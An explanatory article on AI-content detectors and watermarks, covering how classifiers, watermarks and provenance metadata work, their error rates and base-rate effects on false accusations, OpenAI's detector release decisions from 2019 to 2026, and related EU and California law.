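# AI detection tools withdrawn or disputed after false accusations

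## What AI detectors do and how a wrong flag becomes an accusation

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a text, image, recording or video came from an AI system or a person. Companies and researchers began to offer detectors in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its text-writing chatbot, in November 2022. All detectors make mistakes, and these have led to false accusations in education, in publishing and research, and over news images. Some makers and universities have since withdrawn the tools.

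The obligations of a detector's makers and users to the people whose work it checks depend first on what its output means, which varies with how the detector works.

### Three kinds of detector

A classifier works from the finished content alone, without help from the company whose AI may have produced it. Its makers train it on human and AI material until it can separate the two by their patterns. One such pattern is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each next word is to a language model. AI prose tends to have low perplexity. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested the June 2026 versions of both, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, while its competitor Pangram is a trained neural network that does not use perplexity. OpenAI released a classifier in 2023 and withdrew it the same year.

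When a classifier flags an item as AI-made, the flag shows that the item resembles AI output. People write predictable prose too. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points to second-language writers with a narrower vocabulary and to technical fields with standard phrasing.

Schnell also sets out a limit that no classifier can beat. Imagine that human writers produce each possible essay x with probability H(x), that AI systems produce it with probability A(x), and that half of all essays come from each source. Even a detector with perfect knowledge of both probabilities has to guess on essays that either source could have produced. Its lowest possible average error is

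½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |A(x) − H(x)| over all essays. TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no essay could come from both, so the error reaches zero only in the second case. The argument of *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) is that any text-only detector good enough to catch a useful share of AI writing will therefore flag some students whose own prose overlaps with it.

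The formula doesn't show how large the overlap is. It may be small for the best current tools on ordinary prose. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. But one detector's error rate is a poor guide to another's. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on the same academic texts from before ChatGPT, and some wrongly flagged under 1% of them while others flagged nearly all. The worst were simple methods that measure how predictable each word is.

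A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that an AI system puts into its output, and a watermark detector tests for it. In the best-known scheme for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each new word, and the system raises the odds of the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who holds the key can count the green words and work out how likely that count would be by chance. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives the example of a marked passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), 72 of them green. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the count was 4.4 standard deviations above chance, past the detector's cut-off of 4.0. A count that high would occur by chance about five times in a million.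 An unmarked passage, with 51 green tokens out of 91, was 1.15 standard deviations above chance.

A detected watermark is much firmer evidence of where the words came from than a resemblance to AI writing. However, Srinivasan (2024) explains in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so each detector covers only one company's models. The signal also weakens in short passages, after heavy paraphrasing, and in text such as code, where the model has few words to choose between. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

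Finding a watermark in a text does not prove that AI composed it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" because people use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing, and the result can carry the mark. OpenAI, whose text watermark is called textGrain, similarly says that a signal indicates that one of its tools probably processed the content, but does not show how much the tool contributed, who used it or why.

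A metadata reader checks a record attached to the file, not the words or pixels. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can record which tool made or changed a file and cryptographically sign that record. Watermarks and these records are both provenance signals.

A valid signature means the file has not changed since it was signed, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues. But the standard leaves an "exclusion range" of the file unprotected, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). The statements inside the record can also be false from the start. Young and colleagues worry most about signing on personal computers, whose owners can tamper with the software, and they expect some content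 not made by AI to be labeled synthetic. A signature also can't reveal an edit that nobody recorded. Many files have no record at all, since a screenshot is enough to lose it, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of such files as unresolved.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers compute a score, often shown as a percentage, and raise a flag if it exceeds a set threshold. Schnell asks what an instructor should make of a result that reads "98% AI-generated". The figure could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look AI-written, the essay's rank within some reference collection, or a rescaled raw model output, and the instructor cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

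Raising the threshold protects human writers from false flags but lets more AI text through. Two rates describe this trade-off. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold and the kind of text, so testers have to measure them again when either changes.

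Users can shift a detector's threshold without touching a setting, by deciding which results count as a flag. GPTZero labels documents "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The "AI" label produced very few false positives, but also counting "Mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised the false positive rate about tenfold. A school that treats "Mixed" as an adverse result is in effect using a much less accurate detector than the one it read about. Google's detector for its SynthID text watermark instead labels borderline scores "uncertain", using two thresholds to separate them from watermarked and unwatermarked text.

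### How often a flag is right

Neither rate answers the question of a teacher who has a flagged essay on the desk, which is how likely the flag is to be right. The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision. It depends on the two rates above and also on the base rate, the share of all checked items that really are AI-made. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

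precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all items that get a right flag, and the denominator is the share that get any flag. Suppose a university puts 10,000 essays through a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 85%. (Epoch AI's three detectors caught between 82% and 90% of AI passages that imitated a particular author, and almost all of the plainly prompted ones.)

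| AI-written essays | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (15%) | 1,275 | 85 | 94% |
| 200 (2%) | 170 | 98 | 63% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but in the second, more than a third of the flagged students wrote their own essays. If the base rate fell below about 1.2%, wrong flags would outnumber right ones. Less accurate tools do far worse. Schnell's hypothetical detector, which catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, has a precision of 95% when half the essays are AI-written but only 16% when one in a hundred is. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) covers detectors run on Kazakh writing. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of one tool's flags and 97% of another's would be wrong.

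A low false positive rate reassures people more than it should, partly because a teacher seldom knows the base rate for a given class, and that rate can differ between a take-home essay and one written under supervision. Srinivasan thought even a 1% false positive rate was unlikely to be good enough for education.

The false positive rate also applies to each essay, while a student's risk builds up over a whole degree. Someone who hands in 40 essays, each with a 1% risk of a wrong flag, has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are random. The errors are probably less evenly spread, because a student whose normal style resembles AI prose may be flagged repeatedly while classmates never are. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) makes the related point that a flag can reflect a student's background instead of the student's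 conduct.

### From a flag to an accusation

A flag does no harm until somebody acts on it. The route from the program's number to the harm runs through several steps, most of them in human hands:

score → threshold → a person's reading → accusation → finding → penalty or public shaming

A false positive occurs when a human-made item scores above a detector's threshold. A false accusation occurs when a person or institution wrongly accuses someone of AI use or fakery. Either can occur without the other. For example, a teacher who receives a wrong flag might check the document's version history, see that the student wrote the essay over three evenings, and accuse no one.

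A correct detector result can also be used to falsely accuse a photographer. Young and colleagues describe a trick in which someone feeds a real picture to an image generator, obtains a close copy, runs the copy through a detector and uses the result to cast doubt on the original.

A small error can easily grow when people misread a detector's result. Schnell separates four claims that people tend to confuse: that a passage resembles AI text, that AI produced it, that this student used AI, and that the student broke a rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. A teacher could be right about the first three and wrong about the last if the course allowed the tool.

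A wrong flag can be harder to correct when the detector is good. Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a tool more as it improves, and so put the most trust in the failures of the best tools. They are mainly concerned with fakes that go undetected, but the same reasoning applies to an honest writer flagged by a detector that is nearly always right.

Evidence of how a work was written, such as drafts, version history, notes or an oral explanation, can stop the error even at a late stage. Schnell argues for the oral explanation because a conversation can produce evidence beyond the submitted essay. An instructor can ask why the student chose an example, change an assumption, and pick the next question in light of the answer. Oral questioning also produces errors, since nervous or less fluent speakers may do badly on work they wrote themselves, but it at least tests the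 person. If teachers ask for drafts first and drop nine out of ten of the 98 wrong flags in the lower row of the table, about 10 students face a false accusation, compared with all 98 if teachers treat a flag as proof.

Whether anyone asks for drafts should not depend on which teacher a student has, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends agreement across the institution over ad hoc decisions by instructors. An institution can also worsen the error by making the accused disprove it. One student quoted in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit forums, described explaining how AI detectors work to several teachers and school board members in a video meeting. A single anonymous post cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a teenager can end up having to explain a detector that other people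 relied on.

Public accusations often involve no formal finding. Anyone can post a screenshot of a score, and it can spread before the author or photographer can produce drafts or original files.

### Wrong flags and disputed flags

The precision formula assumes that every essay is either human-written or AI-written, but many don't fit either category. Schnell lists a writer who asks an AI system only to correct grammar, another who takes an outline from it and writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rewrites each paragraph. Whoever labels the test data has to classify each of these essays as human or AI-written, and that choice partly determines what the detector's error rates mean.

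A wrong flag falls on wholly human work, and the detector has made a mistake. A disputed flag falls on work that a person wrote and an AI system edited. In that case the detector has picked up a real trace of AI, and the dispute is over whether that trace amounts to misconduct. A more accurate detector would not settle this, because the answer depends on what the school or publisher allowed and whether the writer knew.

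In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before tools like ChatGPT existed, through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of them. The team then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model refine each abstract. At the same threshold, Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, though the findings and the argument still came from the original researchers.

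Karr and colleagues interpret this as detectors penalizing acceptable editing, which goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. Their prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes, which is more than a grammar check does. Some journals would allow that much editing, but some teachers would not. Their claim that the scores cannot show what the AI changed or whose ideas the text contains is better supported.

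The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to mark generated text but exempts tools that assist with standard editing. Puccetti notes that the Act does not define what counts as an assistive purpose.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a flag is correct. When Karr and colleagues ran abstracts from 2023 to 2025 through the same detectors without rewriting them, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. The team declined to call these false positives because it could not tell which of the researchers had used AI.

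## Deciding whether to release a detector

The maker of a detector has the first chance to prevent false accusations, by withholding the tool or limiting who may use it. OpenAI has had to decide this for a series of tools since 2019, and its decisions have varied widely.

The earliest of these detectors was for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. When it published the largest version that November, it also made the detector available for anyone to download. OpenAI put the detection rate at about 95% and said this was too low for people to rely on the detector alone. The detector's mistakes mattered little then, because few people were passing off GPT-2's prose as their own.

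### The 2023 text classifier

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, teachers were looking for a way to recognise its essays. On 31 January OpenAI released a free web classifier. In its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted feedback on whether imperfect tools like this are useful.

The classifier was a language model that OpenAI trained further on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a human and one by AI. OpenAI collected writing it believed to be human from its models' training data and from answers that people had written as examples for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It split each text into a prompt and a response, then had its own models and those of other organisations respond to the same prompts. Matching the topics meant that the classifier had to learn something about the writing. If the human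 essays had been about history and the AI essays about chemistry, it could have scored well by telling the subjects apart.

Pairing does not help with writers who are missing from the training data. OpenAI warned that a classifier like this one is sometimes extremely confident in a wrong prediction when a text is very different from its training texts.

Visitors pasted in a text, and the tool rated it "very unlikely", "unlikely", "unclear if it is", "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI set a high threshold for "likely" so that few human-written texts would receive that rating.

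OpenAI's classifier had high error rates. On OpenAI's "challenge set" of English texts, it labeled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". Judging by the name, these texts may have been harder than average, so the tool may have done better on ordinary prose. OpenAI did not describe the set further, so outsiders could not tell whether it did, or by how much.

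Suppose a school had run 1,000 essays through the classifier, 100 of them by AI, and the published rates applied.

| | Flagged "likely" | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Human-written | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

If AI had written 10% of the essays, only 24% of the flags would have been right, and an essay that wasn't flagged would still have had about an 8% chance of being AI-written. Wrong flags would have outnumbered right ones in any group where AI wrote fewer than about a quarter of the essays.

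OpenAI published a list of its classifier's limits alongside the tool. The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, performed much worse in languages other than English, and was unreliable on code. It could not judge very predictable text, such as a list of prime numbers, because a person and an AI would write the same thing. People could edit AI text to evade detection. The classifier also sometimes labeled human writing as AI-written with confidence.

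A careful reader therefore had enough information to calculate the table above, but OpenAI did not include the calculation. It listed academic dishonesty among the problems that good classifiers could help with, and in the same post told people not to use this one as a primary decision-making tool. That warning could protect students only if their teachers read it and took it seriously.

### The withdrawal

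OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch. In a note at the top of the January post, the company cited the tool's "low rate of accuracy". It added that it was researching better ways to trace the origin of text and had committed to building tools for audio and visual content.

OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing its detector, low accuracy, is hard to interpret because the low accuracy had been public since the first day. Perhaps new tests had gone worse, newer models had become harder to recognise, or feedback had persuaded OpenAI that a tool this weak was no use. The company gave no new error rates and did not describe the feedback it had asked for.

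OpenAI also did not address the verdicts that people already had, or advise teachers who had penalised students because of a "likely" verdict to review those cases. It did not say how many people had used the tool or whether anyone had complained of a false accusation.

The harm that the classifier did in those months is therefore hard to establish. A widely reported false accusation from May 2023, at Texas A&M University–Commerce, involved a different misuse. An instructor pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT could not tell, and it answered yes for work that students had written themselves. The classifier may still have led to false accusations, since most accusations stay between a student and a teacher and are never reported publicly.

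### An image classifier for testers and a watermark for nobody

OpenAI made its next detector, which was far more accurate, available to far fewer people. In May 2024 the company invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a classifier that estimated whether an image came from its image generator, DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, an early version recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. At those rates, 100 DALL·E 3 images and 900 ordinary pictures would produce about 98 correct flags and fewer than five false ones.

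The classifier handled compression, cropping and changes in color saturation well, but some other alterations less well. It also flagged between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' generators, correctly detecting AI but attributing the images to the wrong company. It missed the rest, so the absence of a flag was no evidence that a picture was a photograph.

OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to measure how well the classifier worked and study how people would use it. It had made its earlier, weaker tool available to any teacher with a web browser, but it limited the stronger one to testers. The company may have learned from 2023 to test first, though it did not say so.

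In the same period OpenAI held back a text watermark. The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 August 2024 that the company had debated the project internally for roughly two years and that the watermark had been ready for about a year (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). OpenAI responded the same day by adding an explanation to its May post.

OpenAI described the watermark as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by running the text through a translation system or another AI model, or by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across a very large volume of text.

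OpenAI also objected that a watermark could hurt people even when it correctly flagged their text. It could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. Letters they wrote themselves could carry the mark after ChatGPT had corrected the English.

Critics suspected that the company was also protecting its business. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2024) highlighted two surveys from April 2023 that the Journal had reported. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Xataka On's *OpenAI Has Developed an AI Text Detector That Works Almost Flawlessly* described managers who felt a responsibility to release the tool but feared it could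 damage the business.

Fear of false accusations is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct when it ran the survey in April 2023. Its classifier, with a 9% false positive rate, was still open to everyone, while the unreleased watermark had what the company called a low rate. The suspicion of a commercial motive isn't decisive either. Willison thought a watermark from a single company would be a competitive disadvantage and would also fail, because anyone determined to cheat could switch to an unmarked model. Users' ability to switch gave OpenAI both a selfish reason and a good reason to withhold the watermark, and nobody outside the company can say how much each one counted.

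### A public check for OpenAI's own signals

OpenAI returned to public detection tools in May 2026 with a website where anyone can upload an image to check whether it came from OpenAI. The site looks for signed C2PA metadata and for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which OpenAI now puts into its images. It does not judge how the picture looks. In July the company extended the tool to audio and gave developers an interface for adding the same check to their own software, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

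The tool reduces the risk of a false accusation because its results support a narrower claim. A match is evidence that an OpenAI product processed the file. If there is no match, the result is inconclusive.

This also limits how much the tool can help someone under suspicion. If strangers call a photographer's real picture an AI fake, the photographer can upload it and get no match, but that doesn't prove the picture is real. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, says to treat such a result as an absence of evidence and to add human review where the stakes are high. It also says to read the metadata and watermark results separately, since a file can lose one signal and keep the other.

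### What the law requires

The law then forced the decision for text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure it is detectable as artificial. *Watermarking* (2026) explains that their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible given cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

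Article 50(2) does not specify who must be able to detect AI-generated content. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026, partly answers this. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by August and that it commits them to providing detection systems. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI welcomed the code and asked that it remain flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. The code already makes some allowance for these limits by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens (about 150 English words).

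California's AI Transparency Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. People must be able to upload a file or give a link to check whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The tool must also work through a programming interface. The Act does not cover text. The legislature later moved the Act's starting date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

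OpenAI's public and closed tools are divided in the same way. Its public checker gained audio and a programming interface on 31 July, two days before the California date, while its text detector is closed to the public. OpenAI did not mention California when it announced those additions, so the link is only an inference from the timing.

### The textGrain watermark and its detector

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would begin watermarking text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, for users in the EU. Business customers anywhere can switch on the watermark for text they generate through its API. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the gradual rollout as a response to the law and to the limits of an early technology.

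*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) sets out the method that OpenAI described in its technical report. Before the model picks each token, the system uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with random-looking numbers, with one row per block and several columns. For each column, it adjusts the token probabilities to favor the blocks with high numbers in that column. These adjusted sets average out to the model's original probabilities, so the watermark makes no token more likely overall. The key selects a column, and the model then makes a fresh random choice using that column's probabilities. An "entropy budget" limits how much the key can reduce the randomness of the model's choices, so that answers to a repeated question still vary.

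A detector with the same key rebuilds the table, finds the number that belongs to each token in the text, and converts it to a value Y between 0 and 1. In unmarked text Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and in marked text it tends to be higher. The detector then adds up a score over the n tokens it examines:

T = −Σ log(1 − Y)

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average, and the total for n tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean n. Because this distribution is known, the operator can choose the false positive rate in advance. Unmarked text of 200 tokens would score about 200, exceeding roughly 234 in one text out of 100 and roughly 257 in one out of 10,000. The maker of a classifier has to estimate its false positive rate from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the writing of the students it is later used on.

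Even at a 1% false positive rate, textGrain misses much of the watermarked text. OpenAI tested it in all 24 official EU languages, using 500 artificial English prompts and their translations. Detection ranged from 42.2% of watermarked texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the languages that had scored below 60%, which improved detection there.

If 100 of 1,000 essays carried the watermark, the original settings would flag 69 essays correctly and 9 wrongly in Spanish, and 42 correctly and 9 wrongly in Romanian. Both results are far better than those of the 2023 classifier, which would flag 26 correctly and 81 wrongly. More AI text would escape detection in Romanian, but an innocent writer would face the same 1% risk of being flagged in either language.

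Detection rates also depend on the text's subject, its length and any editing. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for its detector, which found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

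Other researchers have begun to study textGrain without access to OpenAI's detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that it becomes undetectable after less editing than Gumbel-max, an older watermark from Scott Aaronson and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the 2023 classifier. In their analysis, a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens still carries the mark after editing, and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^(−q). Gumbel-max is detectable while 2p + q is below 1, but textGrain, in its default form, is detectable only while p + q is below ½. If q is 0.4, p must be below 0.3 for Gumbel-max and below 0.1 for textGrain, so far more of the marked text has to survive editing for textGrain to be detected. These limits apply to very long texts and can't be converted into a detection rate for a 300-word essay.

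In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) built textGrain into an openly available language model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate OpenAI reported, they detected 89% of 200-token answers. Detection fell to 67% with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts several words and the large one checks them. OpenAI's recipe for speculative decoding brought detection back to 84% but slowed the process slightly. The researchers were promoting a rival watermark, though their figures for textGrain are not unfavorable. Their test shows how well the method can work, but OpenAI's deployed version may use different settings.

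OpenAI limits access to the detector itself to research, academic and similar institutions that study where text comes from, how reliable detection is, or how people understand the results. Institutions must apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. It allows no other uses for now, so a university cannot obtain the detector to check coursework, and a customer who turns on the watermark does not get the detector with it.

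### Public or restricted access

Some people who wanted a watermark are unhappy with this arrangement. On the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson had told the news site EUobserver he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

The best argument on his side is that outsiders cannot check a tool they cannot use. Nemecek and colleagues studied the dispute that followed Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to watermark all text from its new Claude models. Users said the watermark spoiled the output, secretly identified them, or was trivial to remove. The company denied the first two claims and said the mark would survive light editing. The researchers sorted the claims by the evidence needed to settle each one. They found that outsiders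 could fully test only Anthropic's statement that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens on the deployed system, and that statement held up.

For the rest, Nemecek and colleagues had to use a published version of SynthID's text watermark on two open models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. In computer code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, and the detector did little better than chance. Nemecek and colleagues caution that results for a published method may not apply to a company's own version of it. In particular, a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key fits, and outsiders could not distinguish this from using one key for everybody.

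Outside researchers can improve a detector as well as audit it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked only from the description of textGrain to design a test that uses the same inputs as OpenAI's and misses fewer marked texts as the texts get longer.

A public detector would help accused students most against a charge of plain copying, and much less if they are suspected of editing the copied text. Suppose a teacher thinks a student in the EU is equally likely to have written a 300-word answer or copied it from ChatGPT. If the detector would catch 95% of such copied answers and finds nothing, the teacher's suspicion should fall from 50% to about 5%. But if the teacher suspects that the student changed a quarter of the words, the detection rate is 17%, and the suspicion should fall only to about 46%.

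One argument for restricting a detector is that people may misuse its flags. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Its experience supports this concern, since in 2023 it could publish warnings but could not make anyone follow them. A public detector would also correctly flag people's own writing if AI had proofread it. The AI Act does not require companies to mark such text, as Stan notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026). Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that text marking burdens honest users most because they won't bother to remove it.

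The risk of evasion is a weaker reason to withhold a detector. With a public detector, a cheat could change a few words and test again until the flag disappeared. OpenAI limits the number of checks on images and audio and forbids repeated queries meant to defeat a watermark. It could do the same for text. OpenAI also said in 2024 that a cheat can evade detection by having another AI model reword the text, which doesn't require access to a detector.

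Publishing the secret key would be riskier than offering a website, because anyone with the key could work out which words the detector counts and write a marked text in someone else's name. Sander and colleagues propose a compromise in which two keys together produce the watermark. The company would publish one, so that anyone could run a weaker test, and keep the other for a full-strength test that could also reveal tampering with the public signal. Anthropic has instead promised a public interface for checking text for Claude's watermark, though Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic alone will control it.

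OpenAI's restriction currently protects people because schools cannot accuse students based on a tool they cannot obtain. But it also lets OpenAI choose who may test its own product, which is a conflict of interest. Accredited auditors and a shared test procedure, which Nemecek and colleagues recommend, would remove that conflict without opening the detector to everyone. An accused writer needs only a single check and someone who can explain the result, but OpenAI currently offers no way to request a check.

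The table lists OpenAI's decisions in order, including the watermark it held back.

| Date | Tool | Who could use it | Rates OpenAI published | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 output detector | Anyone | About 95% of GPT-2 text detected | To help research on detecting AI text |
| January 2023 | Text classifier, offline since 20 July 2023 | Anyone | 26% detected, 9% false positives | To learn whether imperfect tools are useful |
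| May 2024 | DALL·E 3 image classifier | Approved testers | About 98% detected, under 0.5% false positives | To let outsiders study its accuracy and use |
| August 2024 | Text watermark | Nobody outside OpenAI | None | Easy to evade, and could stigmatize non-native speakers |
| May 2026 | Public check for OpenAI's own signals | Anyone | None at launch | To help people verify where an image came from |
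| October 2026 | textGrain text detector | Approved research and academic institutions | 42.2% to 69.0% detected by language, at 1% false positives, before strengthening | Risk of missed watermarks and false positives |

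## Measuring how often a detector is wrong

OpenAI measured its own detectors, mostly on texts that outsiders never saw. Independent researchers have tested detectors since 2023, and a university or publisher can run the same kind of test before it relies on one:

1. Collect human texts that certainly predate chatbots and resemble the texts the detector will judge.
2. Fix the highest tolerable false positive rate.
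3. Set the threshold on part of the human texts so that the detector stays within that rate, then check it on the rest.
4. Run AI-written texts at that threshold to measure the detection rate.
5. Break both rates down by group of writers, length and genre.
6. Repeat the test after each update.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. The date matters because nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a recent text. Jabarian and Imas then had four AI models write a counterpart of similar length and content to each passage.

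The old texts used to test a detector also have to be the kind of writing it will check. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the Amazon reviews in that test and none of the résumés, even with a threshold tuned for each genre. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared two open detectors and found that one made fewer false positives than the other on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. A university that tests detectors on news articles could pick the wrong one for essays.

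Holding every detector to the same limit on false positives makes the comparison fair, since a score of 0.5 from one detector does not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Jabarian and Imas, who call this limit a policy cap, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet a cap and then compared how much AI text each one missed. Caps between 0.5% and 1% hardly changed how much Pangram missed, while stricter caps made GPTZero and Originality.ai miss more.

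They also tried the thresholds that maximise the detection rate minus the false positive rate. That formula treats a wrong flag as no worse than a missed AI text, which is a poor fit for a disciplinary process. They chose these thresholds on the same passages that they then scored, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, avoided this problem with the detectors they built by setting thresholds on the abstracts of 30,925 papers and measuring errors on others.

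### The rule of three

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that n human texts all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector makes no errors in n tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 for the error rate f. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so f is about 3/n.

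*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero because neither flagged any of its 200 human texts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 150 wrong flags on 10,000 human essays. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 human texts without a single flag. Jabarian and Imas set one of their false positive caps at 1 in 10,000, but their 1,992 human passages could confirm only a rate below about 0.15%, even with no flags.

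When a detector makes at least one error in a test, the tester can calculate a range for its true error rate. Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 5,000 human-written abstracts, and it flagged one as AI-generated. Their 95% interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, or from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 900.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so fifty essays by one student provide less evidence than fifty essays by fifty students. They also give a rate per text, which understates the risk per person. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays from before ChatGPT. Because each applicant had written several essays, an average of 0.8% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. When the researchers also counted Pangram's "Mixed" label as a flag, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6% and 12%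 of applicants at least once, depending on the year.

### Tests from 2023 and 2024

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They used 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of the American essays and 61% of the TOEFL essays, a figure that critics of detectors still quote. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

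The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether plain vocabulary was the cause, the team had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, and the average share flagged rose to 57%. Traces of ChatGPT alone might explain that rise, but when ChatGPT made the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays more complex, the share flagged fell to 12%, which suggests that vocabulary was the cause.

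The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that added AI detection in April 2023, was not among the seven detectors tested, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating*.

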